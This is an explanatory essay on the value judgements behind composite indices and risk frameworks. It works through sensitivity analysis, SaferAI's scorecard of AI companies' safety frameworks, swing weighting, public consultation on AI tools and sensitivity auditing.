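The choices behind an index, such as its weights and aggregation rule, can interact, so testing each one separately can miss their combined effect. In 2005, Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola proposed varying them all together, and tried this on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. A computer picks a combination of choices at random, calculates the ranking and repeats this many times. According to Paruolo and colleagues, the choices can include how to fill gaps in the data, which weights and aggregation rule to use, and whether to leave out an indicator.

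Uncertainty analysis gives each country a range of ranks instead of a single rank. Sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of that variation comes from each choice.

If the weight on research is equally likely to take any value between 30% and 70%, and the average and the geometric mean are equally likely to be used, country A comes first in 42% of cases and country B in 58%. The weight alone accounts for 66% of the variation in which country comes first, and the aggregation rule alone for 11%. The remaining 23% comes from the interaction between them, because the two rules put different countries first only when research has between about 47% and 60% of the weight.

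If the test had varied only the weights and always used the average, A would have come first in 58% of cases instead of 42%. Some published tests vary only the weights. For its fiscal advocacy index, a separate composite built from survey answers, OECD added up weighted scores and used random simulations to test different weights, which cannot show how a geometric mean would have changed the results.

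The 42% depends on the range of weights the tester considered reasonable, so it is also not the probability that A is really the better-prepared country. If the tester let research have between 50% and 70% of the weight, A would come first in 75% of cases. The tester still has to decide which weights are too extreme to include.

Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) gives equal weight to six dimensions, including computing power, utilities and a country's control over its own AI. France scores 88.8, the United States 88.7 and Norway 88.5. Because the gaps are so narrow, Fierce Network sensibly advises readers to treat the three as a group.

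### What the tests hold fixed

NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, reports that the OECD's technical paper on its AI index includes robustness and sensitivity checks as well as results for 2023 and 2024. The results differ considerably between countries and between components.

These checks can show whether a country's score depends heavily on a technical choice, but not whether the Recommendation was the right standard, because every version of the index still measures how far countries have implemented it. If the OECD replaced the five policy recommendations with the five values, and measured how often people harmed by an AI system get a wrong decision reversed, some countries might move much further in the ranking than they would under any change of weights. A robustness test would not reveal this, because the new indicator is not among the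 28. Anyone who wants to know whether the index measures the right thing for a particular decision would have to audit its purpose and assumptions as well as its arithmetic.

Critics of an index often keep its basic design fixed too. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) examines the media company Tortoise's Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries by a weighted sum and is separate from WITSA's index of the same name. The critique covers three steps of a ten-step guide to building an index: weighting, aggregation and robustness testing. It assumes that Tortoise carried out the other seven appropriately. This is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but a country that ranked near the top under every set of weights would still owe its position partly to the seven untested steps.

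### Are equal weights neutral?

Many index makers give every pillar the same weight. India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP) does so in an AI index with three pillars. It adjusts the pillars to have comparable spread, so that none dominates just because its values vary more, and then takes a simple average. It chose equal weights for transparency and "to avoid strong prior judgments on relative importance".

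Equal weights have strong arguments in their favour. Anyone can understand and check a simple average. Equal weights also make it harder for an index maker to favour a country or a client, since any departure from them would need an explanation. And if experts disagree about whether research or skills matter more, a weight of 37% for research would imply more precision than anyone has.

NIPFP also checked its ranking against one based on principal component analysis, a statistical method that can be used to derive weights from patterns in the data. The two rankings were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that choosing between those two sets of weights makes little difference to the index as a whole, but not that the three pillars deserve equal importance. If pillars rise and fall together, almost any weights will give a similar order. Paruolo and colleagues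 also point out that weights from principal component analysis depend on how the scores vary, so they do not reflect anyone's view of what matters.

Equal weights are as much a value judgement here as they would be in HALF. Paruolo and colleagues make this point about the Human Development Index, where choosing income, education and life expectancy and counting them equally both depend on values. Averaging research and skills with equal weights assumes that a one-point gain in one makes up for a one-point loss in the other, which is a strong claim about their relative worth.

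What counts as equal weighting also depends on how the index maker divides up the subject. With two equally weighted pillars, A beats B by 60 to 58. Suppose the index maker splits the skills pillar into school courses and adult retraining, and each country gets its old skills score for both. With three equally weighted pillars, A's average falls to 50 while B's stays at 58, so B now ranks above A even though the evidence about both countries is the same.

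Equal weighting would not have removed this choice for the OECD.AI Index, because its 28 indicators do not divide evenly among five components. As with HALF's datasets and domains, equal weights at one level would mean unequal weights at the other.

The alternatives also have problems. Tortoise based its weights on how comprehensive the source data were, according to *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*. This protects the ranking from poor data, but it can give too little weight to important subjects that are badly documented, such as how people are treated when an algorithm wrongly refuses them a benefit. Other index makers ask experts to divide 100 tokens among the indicators. The weights then reflect judgements of importance, but they will depend on which experts are asked.

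Equal weights are a sensible starting point for an index with many kinds of user, provided its maker can explain its choice of pillars and shows how much countries' ranks change under other weights. They are much harder to defend when the user has a specific purpose. A labour minister in country A has little reason to weight skills and research equally, and may not need an overall score at all. The OECD publishes results for each component as well as the composite, and she would learn more about what to do next from a skills score of 30 than from an overall score of 60.

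## A scorecard for AI companies' safety frameworks

Composite indices can rank companies as well as countries. SaferAI, a French risk management nonprofit, grades the policies in which AI companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. These policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are usually called frontier safety frameworks. SaferAI first released its current ratings in July 2025, as covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), then published the full study that December and revised it in 2026.

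The study covers the twelve companies that published a framework after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic scores highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, comes last with 8%, and the median is 18%.

### How SaferAI grades a framework

The scorecard has 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and what measurements would show that the risk had exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

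SaferAI took the criteria from a 2025 paper by its founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues, who adapted them from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced an earlier version of the ratings, explains that SaferAI drew on other industries because they have refined their methods for decades, but the AI companies' frameworks made no explicit reference to that work.

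Graders give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and then two more checked all the scores for consistency. This is a weaker test than grading the documents afresh. However, SaferAI published every weight and more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so anyone can dispute a grade or recalculate the scores.

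### From one criterion to the total

OpenAI scored 10% on a criterion that measures whether companies attach probabilities to the risks they will accept, because its definition of severe harm gives the size of the harm but not its likelihood. A full answer would set a limit like SaferAI's own example of less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage.

That 10% passes through four averages on its way to OpenAI's total:

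1. **Defining a risk tolerance.** OpenAI gets 50% for describing its tolerance in words, 10% for the criterion above and 0% for a fully numerical tolerance. The average is (50 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 20%.
2. **Setting a risk tolerance.** The definition has 80% of the weight. The process for choosing the tolerance has the other 20%, and OpenAI gets 0% for it. The result is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16%.
3. **Risk analysis and evaluation.** Setting a tolerance has 35% of the weight. Putting it into practice has 65%, and OpenAI gets 34% for that. The result is 0.35 × 16 + 0.65 × 34 = 28%.
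4. **Total.** The average of the four groups is (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4 = 33%.

The criterion accounts for about 2.3% of the total. Full marks would have added 2.1 points to OpenAI's score, putting it ahead of Anthropic. But the number OpenAI chose would hardly have mattered, because SaferAI grades whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company that accepted a one in ten chance each year of killing a million people could get full marks for stating that tolerance in numbers.

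### Changing one weight

With equal weights, committees and audits count as much as the safeguards themselves. Someone who thinks that governance matters mainly because it leads to better safeguards might give it 10% of the weight and the other groups 30% each. The sums for the top two companies are then:

Anthropic: 0.3 × (26 + 21 + 41) + 0.1 × 49 = 31.3

OpenAI: 0.3 × (32 + 28 + 38) + 0.1 × 35 = 32.9

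The table shows the effect on all twelve, calculated from the published scores, which are rounded to whole numbers:

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total, 25% each | Total, governance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | **34.3** | 31.3 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | **32.9** |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.3 | 21.5 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.3 | 22.5 |
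| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.5 | 22.2 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

OpenAI moves into first place, Meta and Google DeepMind pass G42, and Amazon passes Microsoft. If the other three groups keep equal weights, OpenAI leads whenever governance has less than about 19% of the total, so a modest change in weight is enough to put it first. However, OpenAI beats nine of the other companies in all four groups, so no change to the four weights could put any of them ahead of it.

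G42, an Emirati company, ranks third because of its score for governance. SaferAI, which graded the frameworks, discloses that it helped write G42's. G42 probably learned what SaferAI values in the process, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

A single grading decision can also change who comes first. Coverage of known risks is worth 5% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it ("moderately addressed"). If the graders had chosen "partially addressed" (25%), Anthropic would have lost 1.25 points and fallen behind OpenAI.

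### What the criteria reward

SaferAI expects companies to cover the main catastrophic risks in the research literature, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Cohere disagrees with that list and leaves out nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves, because it considers research on their likelihood still immature. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks as emphasising domain-specific risks instead of only catastrophic ones.

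This choice of harms explains only part of Cohere's low score. If Cohere got full marks for covering known risks and for justifying what it left out, it would gain 9 points and rise from twelfth place to eighth. It would still score poorly because it has almost no stated governance.

The scorecard also reflects a value judgement about marginal risk. SaferAI holds that a company's safeguards should not depend on how much risk its rivals accept, so it marked OpenAI and Anthropic down for clauses that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor behaves badly. Someone who accepts OpenAI's defence of its clause would give both companies higher scores.

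### Asking the public

One criterion gives credit to companies that consult the public, or seek guidance from regulators, about how much risk is acceptable. The graders looked for a structured process for gathering public views and for conditions under which regulators must have a say. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Anthropic thanked outside groups for helping with its policy, but the graders didn't count this because the advice wasn't specifically about how much risk to accept.

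Google DeepMind got 10% for drawing on research and information from industry forums. That seems generous, since neither involves the public or a regulator, and the graders found no evidence that the company had asked the public anything.

The criterion rests on the view that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. A critic could reply that most people know little about biological weapons, and that elected governments, not companies, should run such consultations. The criterion partly addresses these objections by accepting guidance from regulators.

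Even so, SaferAI gives public consultation little weight. It counts for just under 0.9% of the total score, about the same as a "strong tone from the top", for which a company can get credit by writing firmly about its commitment to safety. A board committee that oversees risk counts for 2.5%. An exemplary consultation would have raised OpenAI's score from 33.3 to 34.1, still just behind Anthropic's.

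### Grading documents and grading conduct

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge that published an earlier scorecard, hopes that comparison will encourage companies to make firmer commitments and start a "race to the top". A framework that matched the best existing practice on every one of SaferAI's criteria would score 54%, three times the median. A company that calls a commitment impractical therefore has to explain why a competitor was able to make it.

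There is less evidence that scorecards change what companies do. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rival scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that five large companies had published fuller frameworks, but American and European legal deadlines were also approaching. The institute still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". The same month, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

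A more basic objection is that a company's promises may not match its conduct. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without the usual report. Conversely, Campos said that Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. SaferAI's ranking puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that also uses evidence besides the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

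The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks and current harms separately, and a company's two grades can differ. One company got a D for its framework and an F for current harms, while another got an F for its framework and a D- for current harms.

SaferAI replies that outsiders can rarely see what a company does internally but can hold it to a published promise. California can now fine companies up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The fines are a good reason to grade the wording, but they also give companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". xAI made several such changes when it revised its framework in August 2025, and lost marks for them. SaferAI accepts that detailed promises create legal exposure and argues that this exposure makes them useful.

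Because the scorecard grades only published frameworks, a company can also avoid a low grade by not publishing a framework. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, so they are missing from the table rather than ranked below Cohere. A published framework may also matter less where the law already sets rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades but acknowledged that self-governance is much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, partly because China already regulates advanced AI.

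SaferAI's scores are therefore most useful to regulators, investors and others who want to know what a company can be held to. They are a poor guide for a hospital choosing the safest model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives business readers a similar warning about the Future of Life Institute's grades, even though those grades cover more than documents.

### Are older industries a good model?

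How well the companies score depends heavily on the standard used. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 practices that the British government had recommended specifically for advanced AI, and found that none met more than 82% of them. SaferAI's best score is 34%. The two scorecards also used different evidence at different times, so the difference in standards may not explain the whole gap.

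Critics can argue that methods from nuclear power do not suit a technology that changes every few months and has no long record of failures. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, if a company must stop work when a model crosses a threshold, its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

SaferAI calls its standard aspirational and accepts that some of the methods it asks for may not exist yet. Its results suggest that this is a bigger problem for risk analysis and evaluation, where the best existing practices combined would score only 39%, than for governance, where they would score 75%. Boards and auditors can do much the same job in an AI company as in a bank, so low governance scores are hard to excuse. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is much harder, but that doesn't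 explain why no company states the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability.

Older industries don't always follow good practice either. A scorecard that rewards detailed documents could encourage the kind of safety paperwork that did not protect the crew of the Nimrod.

### Since the grading

No company appears to have published a detailed reply to its grades, but several have changed their policies. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause development if the required safeguards weren't ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that paused alone could fall behind, with bad results for safety.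 Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on overall risk. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and includes rules for outside reviews of those reports.

SaferAI's 2026 revision mentions the new policy but does not grade it, and no newer scores seem to have appeared. The published weights suggest how a new grade might affect the ranking. Anthropic got 50% for its policy on halting development, which is worth 3.25% of the total. If that score fell to zero, Anthropic would lose 1.6 points and OpenAI would take first place. But Anthropic got only 25% for publishing models of how each harm could occur, which is worth 4%. If the new reports raised that score to 75%, Anthropic would gain 2 points and stay ahead.

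Under these weights, a company that drops a promise to stop can more than make up for it by explaining the danger in more detail. Anthropic seems to see the exchange similarly, since GovAI describes the new reports as compensation for the changes. The Future of Life Institute, however, recommended that Anthropic reverse a change it made in version 3.0.

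## Stating and choosing values openly

SaferAI published its weights and the reasons for its grades, so anyone can work out how Anthropic's change of policy might affect the company's rank. Readers of the Government AI Readiness Index have to infer the weights from the totals. The simplest way for a framework's makers to avoid this is to write down each value judgement when they make it.

### A record of each choice

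A useful entry lists the options, the choice, the reason, who decided and whom the choice affects. It helps to add the result that each option would give. The housing assessor's record might include these two entries:

| | How to combine the three scores | How many people in serious need the tool may pass over |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Plain average (5, medium risk); double weight for unequal treatment (6, high risk); worst score (9, high risk) | 100 a year, as caseworkers do now; 50; 40, as a paper checklist with a recheck would |
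| Choice | Plain average | 100 |
| Reason | The caseworker's recheck narrows the gap between disabled and other applicants, so unequal treatment needs no extra weight | The tool should be no worse than present practice |
| Who decided | The assessor | The head of the housing department |
| Whom it affects | Mainly disabled applicants | The 60 or so people a year whom the city would pass over; nobody consulted them |

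The first reason contains a factual claim that someone can check, that the recheck "narrows the gap". The recheck cut the errors in the 400 test files from 38 to 12. Suppose 9 of those 12 concern disabled applicants, which makes the error rates 4.5% for them and 1.5% for the others. The gap has narrowed from 5 percentage points to 3, but disabled applicants were 1.7 times as likely as the others to get too low a rank and are now three times as likely. Whether the gap has narrowed therefore depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters, and the assessor may not have noticed that she was choosing between them.

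The second reason explains why the city shouldn't accept more than 100, but not why it should accept 60 when a checklist would pass over only 40. A councillor who reads the entry can ask about that.

An assessor makes dozens of small choices, and recording them all would take time. A sensible rule is to record those where another reasonable option would change the rating.

### Reasons and numbers in the Sentience Readiness Index

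Few frameworks give reasons for their weights, but *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) does. It scores 30 countries and the European Union on how prepared they would be if AI systems turned out to be capable of pleasure or suffering. Policy and the readiness of professions such as law and healthcare each get 20% of the weight. Research, public discussion, institutional engagement and the capacity to adapt each get 15%. The United Kingdom scores highest, with only 49 points out of 100.

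Rost gives policy and the professions more weight because action is most directly needed there and gaps have the most immediate consequences. This is a reason to put them first, but it doesn't explain why they should get 20% each rather than, say, 30%, with 10% for each of the other categories. With those alternative weights, Mexico, which has the highest policy score, would rise from 15th place to 10th, based on the published category scores.

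For most countries, however, the exact weights hardly matter, so rough reasons for choosing them are good enough. When Rost tried equal weights, the order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.995. The scoring is a bigger source of doubt. Rost had language models score each country, and reviewers then corrected the results. When the Netherlands was scored repeatedly, its total ranged from 30 to 50.

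The aggregation rule fits Rost's stated reasons less well. Rost argues that a country with strong research but no suitable laws or trained professionals is less ready than a country with the opposite profile. Yet the index uses a weighted average, so strong research can make up for unprepared professions. All 31 jurisdictions score higher for research than for professional readiness, by 34 points on average. Rost acknowledges that the weighted average may therefore overstate readiness, and reports that a geometric mean would move Italy from 24th to 29th.

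Rost responds to the objection that the index contains contested values by arguing that every composite index does, and that the values in this one are stated openly. Its basic value judgement is that societies should be prepared to respond to credible claims that an AI system is sentient. Some people might reject even that because they think preparing for sentient AI encourages the public to see feelings where there are none. Rost lists this concern among the index's limitations, but changing the weights would not resolve it.

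### Finding where values conflict

Assessors can record only the choices they notice, and *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita Semperena, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to find more of them. It arranges eleven values in a circle, an arrangement borrowed from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, share a motivation, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. One axis runs from conservation (privacy, security and performance) to openness (transparency and explainability). The other runs from universalism, which includes fairness and the public interest, to individual empowerment, which includes people's ability to contest a decision.

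A team using the circle follows five steps:

1. Select the values that matter for the project.
2. Break each value down into criteria. For privacy, one criterion is that people can correct their data.
3. Decide what would show that the system meets each criterion, such as a measurement, a working practice or a document.
4. Identify who should take part. The four groups are developers, auditors, experts in the field and the people about whom the system makes decisions.
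5. Choose a way to explain the system to each group.

Their example is a tool that accepts or rejects life insurance applications. Its developers want to explain each decision, but some explanation methods compare an applicant with people in the training data, which could reveal those people's medical details. The housing tool has the same problem. The city could explain a low rank by describing a similar applicant who ranked higher, but the description might disclose that person's psychiatric history. Developers would want to know whether the method works, while applicants might prefer a vaguer explanation to the risk that a neighbour recognises them.

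The circle can't reveal every conflict. Fairness and privacy, for example, can conflict because bias tests can require sensitive data, yet they are not on opposite sides. Yurrita Semperena and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether the framework works consistently in different settings, and that giving each group suitable information does not alone settle a trade-off. They found plenty of tools that explain fairness to developers and auditors but few for the people affected by the decisions, who could easily be included in the meeting without being able to follow it.

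### Weights from swings

Once a group knows which values conflict, it may still need to weight them. Decision analysts recommend swing weighting, in which people compare the difference between the worst and best available results on each criterion.

Suppose the city is choosing between three ways to rank applicants:

| | People passed over each year | Gap in error rates between disabled and other applicants | Sensitive questions each applicant must answer |
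|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with recheck | 60 | 3 points | 12 |
| Checklist with recheck | 40 | 2 points | 7 |
| Caseworkers alone | 100 | 1 point | 2 |

A panel of residents first imagines a system with the worst result in every column: 100 people passed over, a 3-point gap and 12 questions. If they could move only one column from worst to best, they would choose the first, from 100 people to 40, so they give that swing 100 points. They think narrowing the gap from 3 points to 1 is worth 40% as much, and cutting the questions from 12 to 2 is worth 20% as much, so those swings get 40 and 20 points. Dividing each score by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

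An analyst then scores each option in each column, from 0 for the worst result to 100 for the best, and applies the weights. The checklist gets 81, the tool 42 and the caseworkers 38.

Suppose the city had just asked how important each criterion was. The same residents might well have given 100 points to equal treatment, 40 to the number of people passed over and 20 to privacy. The caseworkers would then win with 75, ahead of the checklist with 63 and the tool with 17. Choosing the caseworkers over the checklist would mean passing over 60 more people a year in exchange for a gap one point narrower and five fewer questions. The residents might accept that trade, but the city would not have asked them about it.

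Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call the question about importance "inadequately defined". They add that their students often say they understand swing weights but then go back to judging importance. The British government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

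The same reasoning applies to the Sentience Readiness Index. Scores for professional readiness run only from 5 to 30, so moving from the lowest score to the highest adds 5 points to a country's total. Research scores run from 20 to 75, so the same move adds about 8 points, despite the lower weight. Research therefore separates countries more than professional readiness does at present. Rost could answer that the weights refer to the whole scale from 0 to 100, which countries may use more fully in future.

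Groups rarely agree on weights at first. In the procedure that Parnell and Trainor describe, each person divides 100 points among the criteria, those with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on the order of the criteria and then on their weights. The analyst records any remaining disagreement and tests whether it affects the result. Even a small disagreement can do so. In the British guidance's worked example, raising one weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others reverses the order of the top two options.

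Like any weighted average, swing weighting lets strengths offset weaknesses. A resident who thinks the city must never accept a 3-point gap can't express that view with a weight and needs a limit instead.

### Asking the public

A panel can also judge whether a risk is acceptable at all. Nesta, a British research foundation, tried this in September and October 2025 with Magic Notes, an AI tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports on 18 small-group sessions with 137 people. Of these, 101 broadly reflected the British public and 36 were receiving social care.

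Magic Notes was first assessed against standard criteria. Participants then learned about AI, social care and the tool, discussed the risks and benefits, and voted on whether councils should use it and on what conditions. In the general group, 72% were comfortable with the level of risk and 15% were not, while 74% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Participants wanted social workers to get informed consent and check every summary, and they had reservations about using the tool with young people or victims of abuse.

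People receiving care did not vote significantly differently from the general group, but in discussion they were more likely to point out that social workers' own notes contain mistakes. They also wanted to help check the summaries. A poll without discussion would probably have missed this.

The 72% is a limited measure of acceptable risk. Even a random sample of 101 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. More importantly, a council cannot tell from people's comfort with "the level of risk" how many wrong summaries it may tolerate. A housing panel would be more useful if it had to choose between passing over 100, 60 or 40 people a year, knowing what each option would cost.

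The briefing participants receive can also affect their answers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that such exercises aim to find out what the public would think if it were better informed, but that participants choose from a limited set of options. Critics object that whoever frames the questions influences the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a Harvard event, the audience's median estimate of the risk that AI could destroy humanity rose from 50% to 70% in one session. The audience may have learned something, or the speakers may simply have been persuasive.

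In Nesta's earlier exercise, the developer of Consult, a tool for analysing responses to government consultations, helped check the video scripts for accuracy and balance, which created an obvious risk of bias. Even so, Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) found that only 45% of participants thought Consult's benefits outweighed its risks, while 29% thought the opposite.

### Who should choose?

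In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts who should set the thresholds at which AI developers must take extra precautions. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average was −1.43 for companies alone, −0.42 for governments alone, and 1.08 for panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. The experts may have been a little biased, since many would be natural candidates for such panels.

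Companies know their systems best and can act fastest, but they profit from a release while others bear much of the risk. Conflicts of interest were among the experts' strongest concerns. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are now setting risk tolerances that a democracy should settle by public deliberation.

Independent experts have less to gain, and a panel without them could easily choose a limit that no test can check. But they often disagree about the facts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found sharp disagreement about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. Even if experts agreed on every probability, they would have no special authority to decide how many people a city may leave without a home.

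Legislatures have that authority, and voters can remove their members. But legislatures are slow, and they can leave the hard choices to others, as the EU did when it left companies to judge which risks are "acceptable" under the AI Act.

The people affected have the strongest claim to be heard, because they bear the consequences and notice harms that others miss. Some of the experts doubted that affected people know enough about the technology to contribute much. This matters less for value judgements than for technical ones, since people can judge whether a six-month wait is worse than disclosing a psychiatric history without understanding machine learning. A more serious problem is that affected people have different interests from one another. Applicants at the top of the waiting list might accept a rule that harms those at the bottom, and people who never applied won't be consulted.

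Dividing the work makes sense. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that citizens' assemblies should set out values and acceptable levels of risk, agree limits on emergency powers in advance, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, because doing so requires speed and expert knowledge. In the housing case, applicants and other residents could recommend a limit, the elected council could adopt it and answer for it, and the assessor could test whether the tool stays within it. The company that sells the tool would supply evidence but have no vote.

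### Is disclosure enough?

Publishing a framework's weights and reasons is a good answer to critics who can substitute their own. A researcher with a spreadsheet, for example, can recalculate the Sentience Readiness Index in an afternoon. Some framework developers treat this openness as a sufficient answer to criticism, but it is a poor answer to a housing applicant, who can't recalculate her place on the list or move to a city with a better rule.

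A fully disclosed value judgement can still be wrong. Suppose the city announced that it would give errors affecting disabled applicants half the weight of other errors, because correcting them takes caseworkers longer. The record would be complete, with options, a reason and a named official. But the extra work doesn't justify treating a disabled person's winter in a shelter as half as bad as anyone else's. The head of housing's limit of 100, with its incomplete reason, is a less extreme case.

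Disclosure makes such faults easier to find, but whether anyone corrects them depends on who has to respond. Nesta reports that the developers of both tools accepted all the public's recommendations. However, more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when the sessions took place, and some participants asked why nobody had consulted them sooner. A city could avoid this by publishing its record before it signs a contract, and by requiring the council to answer objections in writing while it can still choose the checklist.

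## Checking whether a framework's values fit its use

A careful record shows what a framework's makers valued, but people often use frameworks for decisions the makers never considered. For example, a hospital might treat a company's rating of catastrophic risk as proof that a chatbot is safe for patients. Researchers in modelling, educational testing and philosophy have each developed a way to catch such mistakes.

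### Sensitivity auditing

Statistical sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input affects a result. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) proposed sensitivity auditing, which extends this analysis to the purpose, assumptions and values behind any mathematical model that informs policy. Their title quotes a character in an Italian novel who complains that a priest is using Latin to confuse him, and they think experts sometimes use mathematics the same way.

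The auditor works through seven rules, given here in the later wording of Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*:

1. **Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics.** A complicated model can impress people more than its evidence deserves. Some global water models have dozens of inputs, but a simple formula based only on the area of irrigated land gives similar estimates of how much water irrigation takes.
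2. **Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude.** The auditor lists everything the modellers took for granted, including assumptions they have forgotten making.
3. **Detect garbage in, garbage out.** Modellers may understate uncertainty to make a result look firm, or overstate it to delay regulation. One study predicted that the world's farmland would shrink by 438 million hectares by 2050, although estimates of today's farmland are uncertain by about 1,000 million.
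4. **Find sensitive assumptions before they find you.** Modellers do better to test a weak assumption themselves than to let an opponent expose it after publication.
5. **Aim for transparency.** Outsiders should be able to inspect the model and rerun it.
6. **Do the right sums, not just the sums right.** A correct calculation may answer the wrong question or ignore the people who stand to lose.
7. **Perform thorough, state-of-the-art uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.** The auditor varies all the assumptions together, much as an inspector would shake a whole scaffold instead of one ladder at a time.

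The Netherlands' public health institute calculated that overhead power lines added 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year to a total of about 110. Researchers later used assumption hunting to identify 35 assumptions behind this figure. At a workshop that included experts from the institute, they found that the assumptions likely to matter most also had the weakest support. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first. The ministry had asked the institute to calculate the risk on that basis, so the figure was a fair answer to a hypothetical question, but quoting it without the assumption would have made it sound like a finding about actual cases.

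In *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) applied the rules to six cases. One was PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which ranked 79 countries in 2018. They objected to a European Commission document that treated higher scores as a direct cause of economic growth. They also questioned the assumption that pupils everywhere need the same skills, because a country may owe some of its success to unusual features of its curriculum.

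The OECD reported only the standard error of each country's PISA score, which measures chance variation, even though some countries had excluded more than the test's limit of 5% of pupils, including recent immigrants and pupils with special needs. The auditors would prefer a statement such as "country X ranks between 5th and 20th". Under the sixth rule, they criticised PISA for presenting education as a means to economic growth and neglecting personal development.

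Another case was the Ecological Footprint, which compares the natural resources people use with what the planet can renew. It is used to calculate Earth Overshoot Day, the date on which humanity has supposedly used up the year's supply. The auditors found that the result depends mainly on comparing carbon dioxide emissions with the land available to absorb them, a calculation that experts dispute. The method does not account for ageing forests absorbing less carbon dioxide. It also gives credit for replacing a natural ecosystem with more productive plantations, so a government that took the indicator at face value could improve its result by destroying habitats.

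These faults are serious, and varying the inputs would not have revealed most of them. But Saltelli helped write the review, and the team chose the cases, largely from its own earlier critiques. The review shows what the seven rules can uncover. It gives little idea of how often auditors would clear a good model, or whether two teams would find the same faults.

Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to examine a language model's internal workings, using tests based on the model's intended use. The tests score properties such as bias on a graded scale instead of passing or failing the model. An auditor could use them to check a model, but would still have to read a framework to find out which harms it leaves out.

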